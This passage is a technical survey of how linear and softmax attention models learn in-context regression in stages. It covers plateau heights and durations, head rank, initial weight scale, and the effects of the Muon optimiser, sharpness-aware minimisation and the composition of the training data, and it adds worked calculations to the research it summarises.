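The simulation that matched the predicted plateau heights is also relevant to the order and timing of the drops. It used four rank-one heads and six random starting points, and each run lasted roughly 10,000 steps.

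The loss curves had four abrupt drops. The plateau heights do not depend on the scalar equation, so the match in heights does not test the predicted growth of the heads. The later plateaus generally lasted longer, in line with the factor 1/λ². The timing of the later drops varied more from run to run.

For one of the six runs, the researchers plotted the value weights of all four heads against numerical solutions of the scalar equation, and the two matched very closely. The four weights rose one after another, each during a different drop, while the weights that had already risen stayed almost constant. This is the most direct test of the assumed form, because the equation describes the shape of each rise as well as its end. It is a weaker test of when each rise begins, because solving the equation requires a starting value for v.

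The researchers also compared the key vectors on successive plateaus. On each plateau one more head had grown, and its key pointed along the next eigenvector of Λ. The close alignment is consistent with the leftover fading during a plateau. Growth near zero alone would have left a visible component along e₂ in the first head, unless the initial weights were extremely small or happened to favour e₁.

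*To Use or not to Use Muon* contains a smaller simulation (D = 2) that follows the same theory. Under gradient flow, the model learned its two principal components one after the other, with a separate head for each.

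## Head rank, number of heads and initial scale (2025)

A rank-one head can hold only one eigenvector, so each drop in the loss needs a new head. Heads in ordinary transformers have many key-query pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that extra pairs remove most of the long plateaus, even though the model keeps the same 2^D fixed points in function space.

### Several pairs behind one value weight

When head i has R pairs, gradient flow gives

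τ dv_i/dt = Σ_r k_{i,r}ᵀGq_{i,r},  τ dk_{i,r}/dt = v_i Gq_{i,r},  τ dq_{i,r}/dt = v_i Gᵀk_{i,r}.

These equations differ from the rank-one equations only in the sum over r. The first drop takes about as long as in the rank-one case, because a value weight and a pair must grow from near zero together. The value weight is large after that drop and multiplies the gradients of all the other pairs in its head.

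The following estimate shows how much this helps. Suppose a head has already learned e₁, and a spare pair in the same head has k = q = p e_d, where e_d is a missing eigenvector. Its size p obeys

τ dp/dt = v p(λ_d² − λ_d a_d v p²).

While p is small, it grows exponentially at the rate vλ_d²/τ, so its growth takes about τ ln(1/p(0))/(vλ_d²). A new head takes τ/(λ_d²v(0)), where v(0) is its own small initial value weight.

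The active head's value weight v follows from a conservation law that Zhang and colleagues found. For a head with several pairs, v² minus the sum of the squared key lengths stays constant. A head that starts from small weights and learns several eigenvectors therefore has v³ equal to the sum of their λ_d/a_d, so v rises with each eigenvector it learns. The table uses eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, prompts of 31 examples and a starting size of 0.01 in both cases.

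| Eigenvalue to learn next | v of the active head | Wait for a spare pair in that head | Wait for a new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.31 | 39τ | 1,111τ |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 67τ | 2,500τ |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 220τ | 10,000τ |

With a spare pair, the wait is roughly two and a half times as long as the drop that follows, compared with 70 to 90 times as long with a new head.

Actual waits within a head are even shorter, because the spare pairs also grow during the first plateau. While the head's e₁ component grows a hundredfold, its e₂ component grows about 13-fold. A spare pair that has reached 0.13 needs only another 17τ, which is about the length of the drop, so the plateau almost disappears.

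The shape of the loss around the saddle explains the difference. Moving a spare pair in the active head to size ε changes the loss by about −2vλ_d²ε², whereas the change for an idle head is cubic in ε. At the point where the model has learned only e₁, a step of 0.1 along e₂ lowers the loss by 0.0024 with a spare pair, more than ten times as much as with an idle head. The model computes the same function at the saddle in both cases, but a spare pair adds a direction of negative curvature, along which escape is exponential.

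A "pair" here can be a combination of the R trained pairs in a head. The trained pairs all turn towards e₁ at first, since they obey the same equations. But rotating the pairs among themselves changes neither the head's matrix nor the form of the training equations, so we can always describe the head by one combined pair that carries e₁ and R − 1 others that are still small.

### Which plateaus remain

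Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rank with D = 8, N = 31 and nine heads. The eigenvalues were proportional to 1/d and summed to one, so they ran from 0.37 down to 0.05. They trained the model from six random starting points for each rank. The losses in the table come from the formula for the height of each plateau.

| Head rank R | Directions learned at the long plateaus | Loss at these plateaus |
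|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.52, 0.42, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.24 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1.00, 0.52, 0.36, 0.27 |
| 4 | 0, 4 | 1.00, 0.36 |

For R = 2, the loss paused briefly or not at all at the other four levels. The final loss was 0.21 for every rank.

A long plateau occurs when the number of learned directions, m, is a multiple of R. Every active head is then full, so the next direction isn't learned until a head that starts near zero has grown. (The paper's text reverses the condition, giving it as "m divides R", but for R = 2 there is a long plateau at m = 4, and 4 does not divide 2.) If there are enough heads, the number of long plateaus is D/R, rounded up. For D = 8 and R = 3 there should be three, at m = 0, 3 and 6.

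Zhang and colleagues also tracked the value weights directly in a smaller experiment with D = 4, five heads and ranks of two, three and four. A new value weight grew from near zero when the loss dropped after a long plateau, but not when it dropped after a brief one. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since the loss curve alone could not show which weights had changed. The account still combines the training equations with simulations, and Zhang and colleagues reduce the dynamics to a scalar equation only for rank one.

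Rank also matters when eigenvalues are equal. Random starting weights can still separate rank-one heads, though some runs with eigenvalues 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 skipped the plateau. Within one head of higher rank, two directions with equal eigenvalues grow by the same factor, so the early dynamics don't separate them.

### From rank one to full rank

When R = D, one head can hold every eigenvector, so the rule leaves a single long plateau, and the loss curve closely resembles that of merged attention. In their general theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, Zhang and colleagues measure a solution's complexity by the number of units it needs, which in attention means heads. They name merged attention as a case without successive stages because a single head can express the full solution. A separate head of rank D can also express it.

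The resemblance is not exact. The first plateau still involves three small factors, so its length grows as a power of 1/w_init rather than logarithmically. The model also learns the directions in sequence during the descent, each after its own exponential growth. In the example with D = 4, it would learn the weakest direction about 200τ after the first drop. Much smaller initial weights would lengthen the pauses between directions, but would lengthen the first plateau far more.

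Transformers usually divide the model's width equally among the heads, so that RH = D. The number of long plateaus then equals the number of heads. For D = 8, two heads of rank four would give two long plateaus, and eight heads of rank one would give eight. This choice also leaves no spare heads, so the last long plateau must continue until the one remaining head has grown, even if its initial weights are unfavourable. The nine-head experiment always had at least one spare head.

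Both models sum eight products of a value weight, a key vector and a query vector, and both can produce any 8×8 matrix. In the reduced formula, the model with eight rank-one heads has 136 trained parameters. The model with two rank-four heads has 130, because four key-query pairs share each value weight. This small change removes six of the eight long plateaus from the loss curve.

### Too few pairs

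If RH is smaller than D, the heads' matrices add up to a matrix of rank at most RH, and the model cannot reach the full solution. Based on the order of learning, training from small weights should learn the leading RH eigenvectors and then stop, although the experiments on rank did not cover this case. For D = 8 and RH = 4, the loss would end at 0.36 instead of 0.21. As prompt length goes to infinity, the full model's loss goes to zero, but the smaller model's loss would fall only to 0.23, the sum of the four missing eigenvalues.

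A theorem about the optimal weights supports this inference. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, studied the same regression task with a single head whose key-query matrix has rank at most r. They proved that keeping only the first r eigenvectors, each with the coefficient N/((N + 1)λ_d + tr(Λ)), gives the lowest loss. This coefficient equals λ_d/a_d, the coefficient at the fixed points of the separate model. Since the loss depends only on the sum over heads, the result also applies to several heads, with r = RH. The fixed point that keeps the first RH eigenvectors is therefore a global minimum in this model, although it is a saddle in a model with enough additional heads.

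Shi and colleagues did not study the path of training, so their theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches this minimum. They were interested in r as a measure of model size, and they argue that a smaller model is less sensitive to noise along the weak directions because it ignores them.

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives a similar optimum for a task whose hidden rules vary more in some directions than in others. At this optimum, one-layer linear attention of limited rank keeps the leading eigenvectors of the rules' covariance and shrinks each according to the noise in the prompt.

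The condition on RH applies only to linear attention, where the heads' raw scores add up. With a softmax, each head transforms its own low-rank scores before the model combines the results. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that six-layer transformers with eight heads failed at in-context regression unless the rank of each head was close to the dimension of the inputs. For such models, a large total number of pairs does not make up for a low rank in each head.

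### More heads

In merged attention, extra heads add no stages because all the heads grow in parallel. With separate weights, extra heads can speed up learning. In simulations for their general theory, Zhang and colleagues used three nonzero signal strengths in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and varied the number of heads or hidden units. More heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention, while more hidden units had little effect on an ordinary linear network.

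This happens because the length of the next plateau depends on how close the heads' starting values are. Suppose the leading head starts at 0.01 and follows the earlier equation for three equal factors, with c = 1. By the time it escapes, at 100τ, a head that started at 0.005 has only reached 0.01, but one that started at 0.009 has reached 0.09, which makes the next plateau about nine times shorter. If the initial weights come from a fixed distribution, having more heads makes it more likely that the second-largest starting value is close to the largest. In a two-layer linear network, by contrast, the separation in timing comes from differences between directions in the data, and all the units share it.

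The effect of adding heads depends on how the initial scale changes with their number, so the condition that the distribution is fixed matters. In the experiments on rank, the variance of the initial value weights is inversely proportional to the number of heads, H, so going from four heads to 16 halves the typical value weight of each head. The smaller weights lengthen the plateaus, which works against the benefit of having more candidates.

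### The scale of the initial weights

All the results on stages so far assume small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues varied the scale for both parametrisations, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ for merged weights and from 0.02 to 0.8 for separate rank-one weights. Larger initial weights shortened the single plateau in the merged model and every plateau in the separate model. At the largest scale, the loss of both models decayed smoothly and roughly exponentially.

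The plateau formulas explain why the two ranges are so different. With eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the merged model's plateau lasts 12τ at a scale of 10⁻¹ and 73τ at 10⁻⁶, only six times as long. For the separate model with four heads, a scale of 0.02 gives a typical value weight of 0.01 and a first plateau of about 625τ. At a scale of 0.8, the same formula gives 16τ, not much longer than the drop itself, which takes 10τ. At 10⁻⁶, the separate model's first plateau would last more than twelve million τ.

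Large initial weights remove the plateau because no factor has to grow before the others can learn. The gradient for each weight contains the other factors in its product, so if these are already large, the loss falls fastest at the beginning. In the extreme case, called lazy learning, the weights change so little relative to their size that the model is approximately linear in them. Merged attention with a fixed value weight is exactly linear in its weights and has the same smooth decay. Theorists call the opposite regime, with small initial weights and sudden drops in the loss, rich learning.

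Intermediate scales give curves with features of both. Suppose that each of the four eigenvectors has its own aligned head and that all the heads start at v = 0.2, a typical value for a scale of 0.4. According to the scalar equation, the drops are half complete at about 25τ, 46τ, 105τ and 435τ. The first two almost merge, since the second begins only about 7τ after the first is nearly over, but a plateau of about 250τ precedes the last. The curve would therefore decline fairly smoothly at first and have a distinct step late in the run.

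Zhang and colleagues found in their general study that networks initialized at intermediate scales pass less close to the saddles but still learn solutions in roughly the same order of complexity. They also showed that stages can occur without small initial weights. When a linear network started with large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, its loss fell at once and then went through plateaus and drops. They conjecture that stagewise learning depends on how close the initial weights are to a setting that uses only a few effective units. Random weights are close to such a setting when they are small, but almost never when they are large.

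Ordinary training often starts between the two regimes, so the formulas for small weights do not reliably predict how long its plateaus last. Zhang and colleagues compare their intermediate curves to the way language models develop induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This resemblance does not establish a common cause. Learning can still be sequential when the loss falls gradually, because neighbouring drops can overlap while the model learns the stronger directions first.

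## How the optimiser and the training data alter the stages (2026)

The 2025 analysis describes gradient flow on a loss averaged over all possible prompts, with hidden rules that vary equally in every direction. Later studies change these conditions. The choice of optimiser matters most, because one now common in language-model training eliminates the stages.

### Muon and its simplified form

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices. Developers have adopted it because it trains networks faster than older methods, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. Muon combines the gradients of recent steps into a matrix with singular value decomposition USVᵀ, then discards S and uses UVᵀ as the update, so every nonzero singular value of the update is one. Computing the decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which use matrix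 multiplications.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses a simpler method, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and only the current gradient. As the step size goes to zero, this method becomes spectral gradient flow.

Spectral gradient descent sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to one. Near a saddle, singular values of 0.0001 and 0.000001 both become one, so the small gradient doesn't slow the weights' escape.

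In the two-layer linear network with modes of strength 3 and 1, the strong mode was complete under gradient flow before the weak one had grown noticeably. Under spectral gradient flow from very small weights, both strengths grow as t² and reach 1 at t = 1. The weak mode is then complete, while the strong mode keeps growing until it reaches 3 at t = 1.7.

### Why all heads grow together

For linear attention, the analysis collects the keys of all heads as the rows of a matrix K, the queries as the rows of Q, and the value weights on the diagonal of a matrix V. It assumes that there are D heads, and that head d starts with its key and query exactly along the eigenvector e_d and with all three factors equal to a small number. The heads then never mix. Under gradient flow, the value weight of head d grows at the rate

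g_d = λ_d²v_d² − λ_d a_d v_d⁵,

in units of 1/τ. This is the scalar equation of Zhang and colleagues, applied to all heads at once.

Because the keys lie along different eigenvectors, the rates g_d are also the singular values of the update for K, and the same holds for Q and V. Near zero, they differ greatly. With every head at v = 0.01 and eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.1, the two rates are in the ratio 16 to 1. Spectral gradient flow replaces each positive rate with one, so

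dv_d/dt = 1 until v_d³ = λ_d/a_d,

and, for negligible starting weights,

v_d(t) = min(t, (λ_d/a_d)^(1/3)).

The table compares the two methods for the usual four eigenvalues and prompts of 31 examples. Time in spectral gradient flow has a different unit from τ, so only relative times are comparable. The last column assumes all heads start at the same small value.

| Eigenvalue | Time to completion, spectral flow | Relative time, spectral flow | Relative time, gradient flow |
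|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 16 |

The strongest direction still finishes first, but only because it needs the smallest weight. For long prompts, v_d³ must reach 1/λ_d, so completion time is proportional to λ_d^(−1/3).

The loss falls once, from 1.00 to 0.93 at t = 0.5, 0.51 at t = 1 and 0.14 at the end. It starts almost flat because each head's contribution grows as t³. The length of this flat stretch barely depends on the initial scale. Starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 delays completion by only about 0.01 in t, whereas under gradient flow it would make the first plateau a hundred times longer.

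### The grouping of the weights

Unlike gradient flow, Muon follows a path that depends on how we arrange the weights in matrices, because the arrangement changes the singular values. With the value weights on the diagonal of V, spectral gradient descent gives each of them a step of the same size. If they formed a single column instead, the column would have only one singular value, and the method would rescale it as a whole. The keys and queries would still grow equally fast, but the value weights would grow in proportion to λ_d², with a 16-fold difference between the strongest and weakest directions in the example. All heads would still start at the same time, but at different rates.

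In the full model, each head has its own value matrix, and the key and query matrices have an extra column. The paper uses the reduced matrices because they make the equations solvable. In a simulation of spectral gradient descent on the full matrices, the heads still grew together. Developers usually apply Muon to the joined matrices of all heads, but the team behind the language model GLM-5 found it better to treat each head separately.

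The aligned start is a stronger assumption here than in the 2025 analysis. Under gradient flow, a small head turns towards the leading eigenvector because that component grows fastest. Muon makes the components grow at similar rates, so the head does not turn towards any single eigenvector. The proof therefore does not cover random starts. In the paper's simulations of random starts, with two heads for D = 2, three heads for D = 3 and 20 heads for D = 2, all the heads grew at the same time. With 20 heads, gradient descent activated only as many as the task required, while the spectral method activated all of them.

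### What Muon gains and loses

Besides training faster, Muon learns weak or rare features at about the same time as strong ones. But it loses simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit simple functions before complex ones. The paper argues that learning in order of complexity can help a network find structure that several tasks share. Three experiments outside linear attention test this idea.

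In one experiment, small convolutional networks classified images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also revealed the answer. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit for longer, while the one trained with Muon started using the pixel earlier. When the two cues conflicted after training, the gradient descent network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. But when the pixel was brighter, the gradient descent network learned the pixel first, and the Muon network did better on images without it.

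The second experiment used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources, connected by a shared layer of 64 units. Training covered 14 of the 49 input-output combinations, and the underlying mapping was the same for all of them. Both stochastic gradient descent and spectral gradient descent fitted the training combinations perfectly, but only stochastic gradient descent generalised to the other 35. The shared layer it trained had a rank of about four, the dimension of the underlying task.

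The third trained a two-layer softmax transformer to continue sequences that step around the numbers 1 to 8 by a fixed amount. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, the model handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, but when trained with Muon it handled −2 poorly.

This last result is fragile. Stochastic gradient descent also failed on the unseen step when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or feedforward layers, or reduced the head rank from 12 to 8 or 4. The first three changes are standard in language models. Some evidence points to the order of learning as the cause. Adam and its variant AdamW also failed, but AdamW succeeded when the researchers switched on the weights gradually, one head after another. But this success depended heavily on the learning rate,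 and presenting the training steps in order of difficulty did not help Muon.

Equal steps also cause a problem once a direction is almost learned. Its gradient is then mostly noise, which orthogonalisation enlarges to a full step. In the paper's linear networks, the learned strengths oscillated around their correct values, even with momentum.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation with separate weights

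At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights without changing its size. The aim is to find minima where small changes in the weights raise the loss only slightly.

Gangavarapu and colleagues analysed SAM on separate rank-one heads, using the form of the weights that Zhang and colleagues assume. In a growing head, the value weight, key and query all have size v, and the uphill move shortens each of them by ρ/√3. The early growth rate λ²v² then becomes λ²(v − ρ/√3)². To first order in ρ, this gives their equation,

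τ dv/dt = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v.

SAM therefore slows the early growth of every direction. It has the same fixed points as gradient descent, as long as the perturbation never cancels the gradient.

Gangavarapu and colleagues compare how evenly SAM and gradient descent learn the different directions. They divide each direction's early growth time by the total for all directions and calculate the entropy of the resulting shares, which is highest when all the times are equal. They prove that SAM gives a higher entropy than gradient descent if ρ is less than (√3/2)ε, where ε is the starting value of v. If ρ is larger, then according to the equation the head shrinks from the start and never grows.

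The equation determines the size of the difference, which the theorem leaves unspecified. The following example uses long prompts, ε = 0.01, a target of 0.1λ^(−1/3) for each head, and ρ = 0.0043, which is half the permitted maximum.

| | Gradient descent | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Time for eigenvalue 0.4 | 579τ | 819τ |
| Time for eigenvalue 0.1 | 9,536τ | 13,393τ |
| Ratio of the two times | 16.5 | 16.3 |
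| Entropy for eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.884 |

If the times were equal, the entropy would be 1.386. The ratio stays above 16 even at the largest permitted ρ, because λ² multiplies both terms of the equation. The stages occur later but are otherwise almost unchanged.

Gangavarapu and colleagues also report 25 simulated runs in which the drops were more evenly spaced under SAM and the median test loss was lower. These runs started from general random weights, which the theorem does not cover. The effect in the table is so small that it would hardly be visible in a loss curve, so the difference probably has another cause, such as a larger perturbation or its effect on the idle heads. The paper's introduction describes SAM as speeding up the complex features. The equation supports this only in a relative sense, since SAM slows the weak directions too.

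### SAM with merged weights

For merged weights and white inputs, the same paper obtains an equation for the total value strength S:

τ dS/dt = 2S(√D − κS) + 2ρκS^(3/2).

Without the last term, this is the sigmoid equation from the 2025 analysis. That term is positive, so SAM shortens the single plateau slightly. With D = 4, N = 31 and ρ = 0.05, S takes 1.73τ to grow from 0.0001 to 0.1 under gradient flow, and about 0.004τ less under SAM.

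Gangavarapu and colleagues found this speed-up puzzling, since SAM normally slows training, and suggested that the model may be too simple. A more likely reason is that they perturbed the merged model's two layers separately, but perturbed all the factors of a head together when the weights were separate. In the smallest merged model, with loss (1 − vu)², suppose both weights have a small value x. If SAM perturbs only v, u keeps its size and the remaining error grows, so v grows slightly faster. If SAM perturbs both, each shrinks by ρ/√2 and the growth rate falls from about x to about x − ρ/√2. Ordinary SAM perturbs all weights together, so it should lengthen the merged plateau as well. With either version, the loss still drops only once, so there is no order of stages for SAM to change.

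### From SAM to the training data

When Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, a variant of SAM reached a lower evaluation loss than AdamW but needed about six times as long and twice the memory. They therefore looked for a way to even out learning by changing the data.

In linear attention, giving harder features more weight in the training data has a much larger effect than SAM. The time before the model learns a direction is proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the direction's eigenvalue, so doubling a weak eigenvalue would cut that time to a quarter. Gangavarapu and colleagues did not prove a theorem about such a change, but in their simulations the drops in loss were more even when they repeated prompts with the harder features.

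Language models have no known list of features with eigenvalues, so the researchers used the training loss as a guide. They trained Pythia-70M, a small language model, on a third of MathInstruct, a set of about 262,000 maths problems with solutions, and recorded its loss on each example at five checkpoints. A clustering algorithm divided the examples into two groups by these losses. The researchers added extra copies of the higher-loss group, about 38 per cent of the data, to the training set. They then fine-tuned four larger models for three epochs and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

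| Model, trained with AdamW | Original data | Hard examples repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Phi-2 | 56.5% | 58.0% |

The table reports each model's final-epoch checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which may inflate the scores slightly. A control experiment shows that the extra training steps do not explain the gains. Repeating the same number of random examples gave 54.2 per cent for Qwen and 28.3 per cent for Llama, and repeating easy examples gave 53.0 and 26.6 per cent.

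These results support repeating hard examples, but they do not test the theory of stages. The researchers did not measure plateaus or the order in which the language models learned features, and a high loss in a small model is not the same as a low eigenvalue. Repetition also helped when they trained Phi-2 with Muon, raising the average from 57.2 to 58.0 per cent. If Muon already makes the model learn features evenly, as it does in linear attention, at least part of the benefit must come from something else.

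### Tasks from low-dimensional subspaces

The 2025 analysis gives the inputs different variances in different directions and the hidden rule w the same variance in all of them. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses white inputs and restricts w to a subspace with fewer dimensions than the inputs.

They compare two ways of choosing w. With task diversity, w comes from one of two normal distributions, chosen with equal probability for each prompt. Each covers an r-dimensional subspace. The subspaces share n directions and are otherwise orthogonal, so together they span q = 2r − n dimensions. Without diversity, w comes from a single normal distribution that covers all q dimensions evenly. The total variance of w is one in both cases.

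For q = 12, r = 9 and n = 6, the single distribution has a variance of 1/12 in every direction. With two distributions, the average variance is 1/9 in the six shared directions and 1/18 in the other six, because each of those appears in only half of the prompts.

The model has one head with full D×D key and query matrices and a value weight v. Both matrices start at α times the identity, where α is small, and v starts at α√q. Every vector is an eigenvector of the identity, so the eigenvectors of the covariance of w are also eigenvectors of the starting matrices. Symmetry preserves this during training. The model therefore doesn't have to find the task directions, only learn a size for each.

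Let s_d be the variance of w along direction d, and p_d the eigenvalue that the key and query matrices have in common there. For long prompts without noise, gradient flow reduces to

τ dp_d/dt = s_d v p_d(1 − v p_d²),  τ dv/dt = Σ_d s_d p_d²(1 − v p_d²).

A direction is complete when v p_d² = 1. While all the weights are small, p_d grows in proportion to e^(s_d V), where V is the accumulated value weight, so the shared directions grow fastest. In the example, the growth factor for their eigenvalues is the square of the factor for the other directions.

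These equations also give the length of the plateau, which is about

(τ/α)(q + n)/(√q + √n)

with diversity and τ√q/α without it. For α = 0.01, the two values in the example are 304τ and 346τ. When the shared directions are complete, v is about 1.8 and multiplies the gradients of all the others, so these follow only about 20τ later. Kwon and colleagues reach the same picture by a different calculation, which uses discrete training steps and an assumed form of the weights. They conclude that the model spends the plateau learning what the tasks share, and then learns the rest quickly.

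The 2025 rule for head rank also predicts one long plateau, since a single full-rank head can hold every direction. Changing the distribution of w therefore preserves the main stage but shortens it, and the variances of w, rather than the eigenvalues of Λ, now determine the order.

The speed-up in this model is modest. With two subspaces and small initial weights, the formula shortens the plateau by at most 17 per cent, when about a sixth of the directions are shared. The speed-up comes from the uneven variance that overlapping tasks create, and it does not require separate tasks. In linear attention, the average loss depends on the distribution of w only through its covariance, so a single normal distribution with variances of 1/9 and 1/18 would train the model in exactly the same way. Kwon and colleagues also observed a shorter plateau in GPT-2 with 15-dimensional inputs and q = 12, but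 the cause may differ because a softmax model could respond to other features of the mixture.

### Few training prompts

All these calculations average over an unlimited supply of prompts. In 2024, *Spin glass model of in-context learning* studied limited data and found that separate weights gave a lower error on new tasks only when training prompts were scarce.

The amount of data matters partly because too few prompts cannot determine all the weights that affect the prediction. The study fixes the value matrix at the identity, so the merged prediction is linear in the trained matrix, and each training prompt supplies one linear equation. For D = 10, the prediction depends on 110 entries of that matrix. Ten prompts leave at least 100 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the training loss, whereas 1,000 prompts are enough to determine all 110 entries. In the study's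 simulations, the trained matrix approached the single correct solution with 1,000 prompts but not with ten.

When there are fewer than about D² training prompts, many matrices fit them equally well, and the path of training determines which one the model reaches. Merged and separate weights follow different paths, so they can differ on new tasks even if both fit every training prompt. Only one matrix fits when there are many more than D² prompts, so both parametrisations must approach it.

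The comparison does not show whether the stages still occur with limited data, because the merged model's value matrix is fixed. Even with unlimited prompts, that model would not have the kind of plateau described in 2025.

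## Tests with softmax, larger inputs and mixed tasks (2024 to 2026)

The theory of stages describes linear attention, mostly with four-dimensional inputs, prompts of one length and a new rule w in every prompt. Researchers have also studied training outside these conditions, and their results support the theory to different degrees. In one case, the same training equations apply and predict the loss at each plateau. In others, only the shape of the loss curve matches the theory. In still others, training passes through stages, but these could have other causes.

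### Prompts of varying length

Language models learn to predict every token of a text, so they train on contexts of many lengths at once. When Zhang and colleagues trained linear attention this way, on contexts of 1 to 31 example pairs, the earlier formulas still held with 1/N replaced by its average over these lengths.

The reason is that the prompt length affects the training equations only through E(Λ̂²), the average squared in-context covariance. Multiplying out Λ̂² gives N² products of two examples. In most of them the examples are different and independent, so the average is Λ². In N of them an example meets itself, and the average is 2Λ² + tr(Λ)Λ. These make up a fraction 1/N of the products, so for varying lengths

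E(Λ̂²) = (1 − E(1/N))Λ² + E(1/N)(2Λ² + tr(Λ)Λ).

Short prompts dominate the average of 1/N, so even lengths from 1 to 127 are equivalent to a fixed length of only about 23.

The trained weights are a compromise between prompt lengths. For eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the final loss averages 0.38 across lengths, but the formulas give 1.9 for prompts with one example and 0.21 for prompts with 31. With only one example, the trained model does worse than a model that always answers zero, which has a loss of 1.0.

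The simulated plateaus match the heights from these formulas, so the equations hold for this kind of training. The timing is less clear. The plotted runs for separate weights extend to about 40,000 steps, compared with about 10,000 for fixed-length prompts. The plateau formula doesn't explain the difference, because a head's early growth doesn't depend on N.

### Larger inputs

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models, with eight heads each, on inputs with 32 and 64 dimensions, using 127 examples per prompt and eigenvalues proportional to 1/d. In the model with separate weights, the heads had rank four for D = 32 and rank eight for D = 64, so that RH = D. The loss curves were noisier than for small inputs but had a similar shape. The plots cover 10,000 to 20,000 steps for merged weights and more than 400,000 for separate weights.

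The earlier formulas show why it would be hard to see every stage in such a run. By the head-rank rule, each separate model should have eight long plateaus. For D = 32, the first drop should lower the loss from 1.00 to 0.52, and the last should lower it by less than 0.02. The plateau before the last drop depends on the 29th eigenvalue, which is 1/29 of the largest, so with the same initial value weight it would last 29² = 841 times as long as the first.

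Zhang and colleagues do not compare the plateau heights in these curves with the predicted heights, so this test concerns the shape of the curves. They conclude only that their findings do not break down in higher dimensions.

### Softmax attention

For the softmax test, Zhang and colleagues kept the four-dimensional data and the same numbers of heads, and trained each model from six random starting points. With merged weights, the loss again dropped abruptly once. With separate rank-one weights, it dropped abruptly several times, but kept falling slowly between drops instead of staying level. The plot for separate weights covers about 20,000 steps, twice as many as the corresponding plot for linear attention.

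A short calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests why the pattern survives at least at the start of training. While the scores are small, the softmax gives example n a weight of about (1 + s_n − s̄)/N, where s_n is its score and s̄ is the average score in the prompt. For long prompts, head i then contributes approximately

v_i ȳ + v_i(β − ȳx̄)ᵀU_i x_q,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and outputs in the prompt. Both averages are close to zero in a long prompt, so the second term is nearly the formula for linear attention. The first term is the same for every query and only adds noise, but the heads can cancel it if their value weights add up to zero. A merged head therefore still multiplies two trained factors in the useful term, and a separate head multiplies three.

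The approximation fails once the scores are large, so it cannot predict the later drops. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the contrast between one drop and several also occurs with softmax. The experiment supports the shape of the curves but does not show that the scalar equation or the plateau heights apply to softmax.

### Prompts that share a rule

Every prompt in these tests has its own rule w. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a fraction p of the training prompts the same rule w₀. A model can then lower its loss by storing w₀ in its weights, which researchers call in-weight learning.

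This change invalidates the reduction of each head to the single term v βᵀU x_q, which relies on the weights a and b staying at zero. They do so in the original task because the first and third moments of w are zero. With a shared rule, the mean of w is pw₀, and the third moments no longer vanish either. If a and b start at zero and the other weights are small, then for long prompts

τ da/dt ≈ pΛUΛw₀,  τ db/dt ≈ p v(w₀ᵀΛw₀)Λw₀.

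Both weights begin to grow whenever p is above zero. The weight a adds the term aᵀΛU x_q to the prediction, which is a fixed linear function of the query and does not use the outputs in the prompt. When UᵀΛa equals w₀, this function is the memorised rule. The model can also store w₀ in b, but the average squared output in the prompt then scales the answer.

Memorisation and in-context learning are hard to separate during training. The value weight v multiplies the gradients of both b and U, so both abilities can develop from the same initial plateau. The shared rule also strengthens the in-context signal along w₀, because E(wwᵀ) changes from I to (1 − p)I + p w₀w₀ᵀ.

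The experiment used merged weights with eight heads, D = 4, N = 31 and inputs with variance 1/4 in each direction. The fraction p ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. The researchers measured the training loss, the loss on prompts with fresh rules and the loss on prompts with the fixed rule. When p was larger, the training loss and the fixed-rule loss were lower right after the first abrupt drop.

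The best answer from memory alone, ignoring the prompt, is p w₀ᵀx_q. If w₀ has the typical squared length of 4, the training loss of this answer is 1 − p², which is 0.96 for p = 20 per cent and 0.36 for p = 80 per cent. A model that only learns from the prompt reaches 0.14 for any p, so pure memorising has a lower loss only when p is above about 93 per cent. A trained model can combine the two methods.

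An abrupt drop still occurs with mixed tasks, but the equations for the original task no longer describe the whole model. Zhang and colleagues leave analyzing the extra terms to future work.

### Softmax heads that divide several tasks

Mathematical analyses of softmax attention need stronger assumptions. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts that pose several regression tasks at once. Each output vector is a hidden matrix times the input vector, plus noise. After a fixed rotation of the inputs and outputs, this matrix splits into blocks, one for each task. Each task uses its own part of the input to determine its own part of the output.

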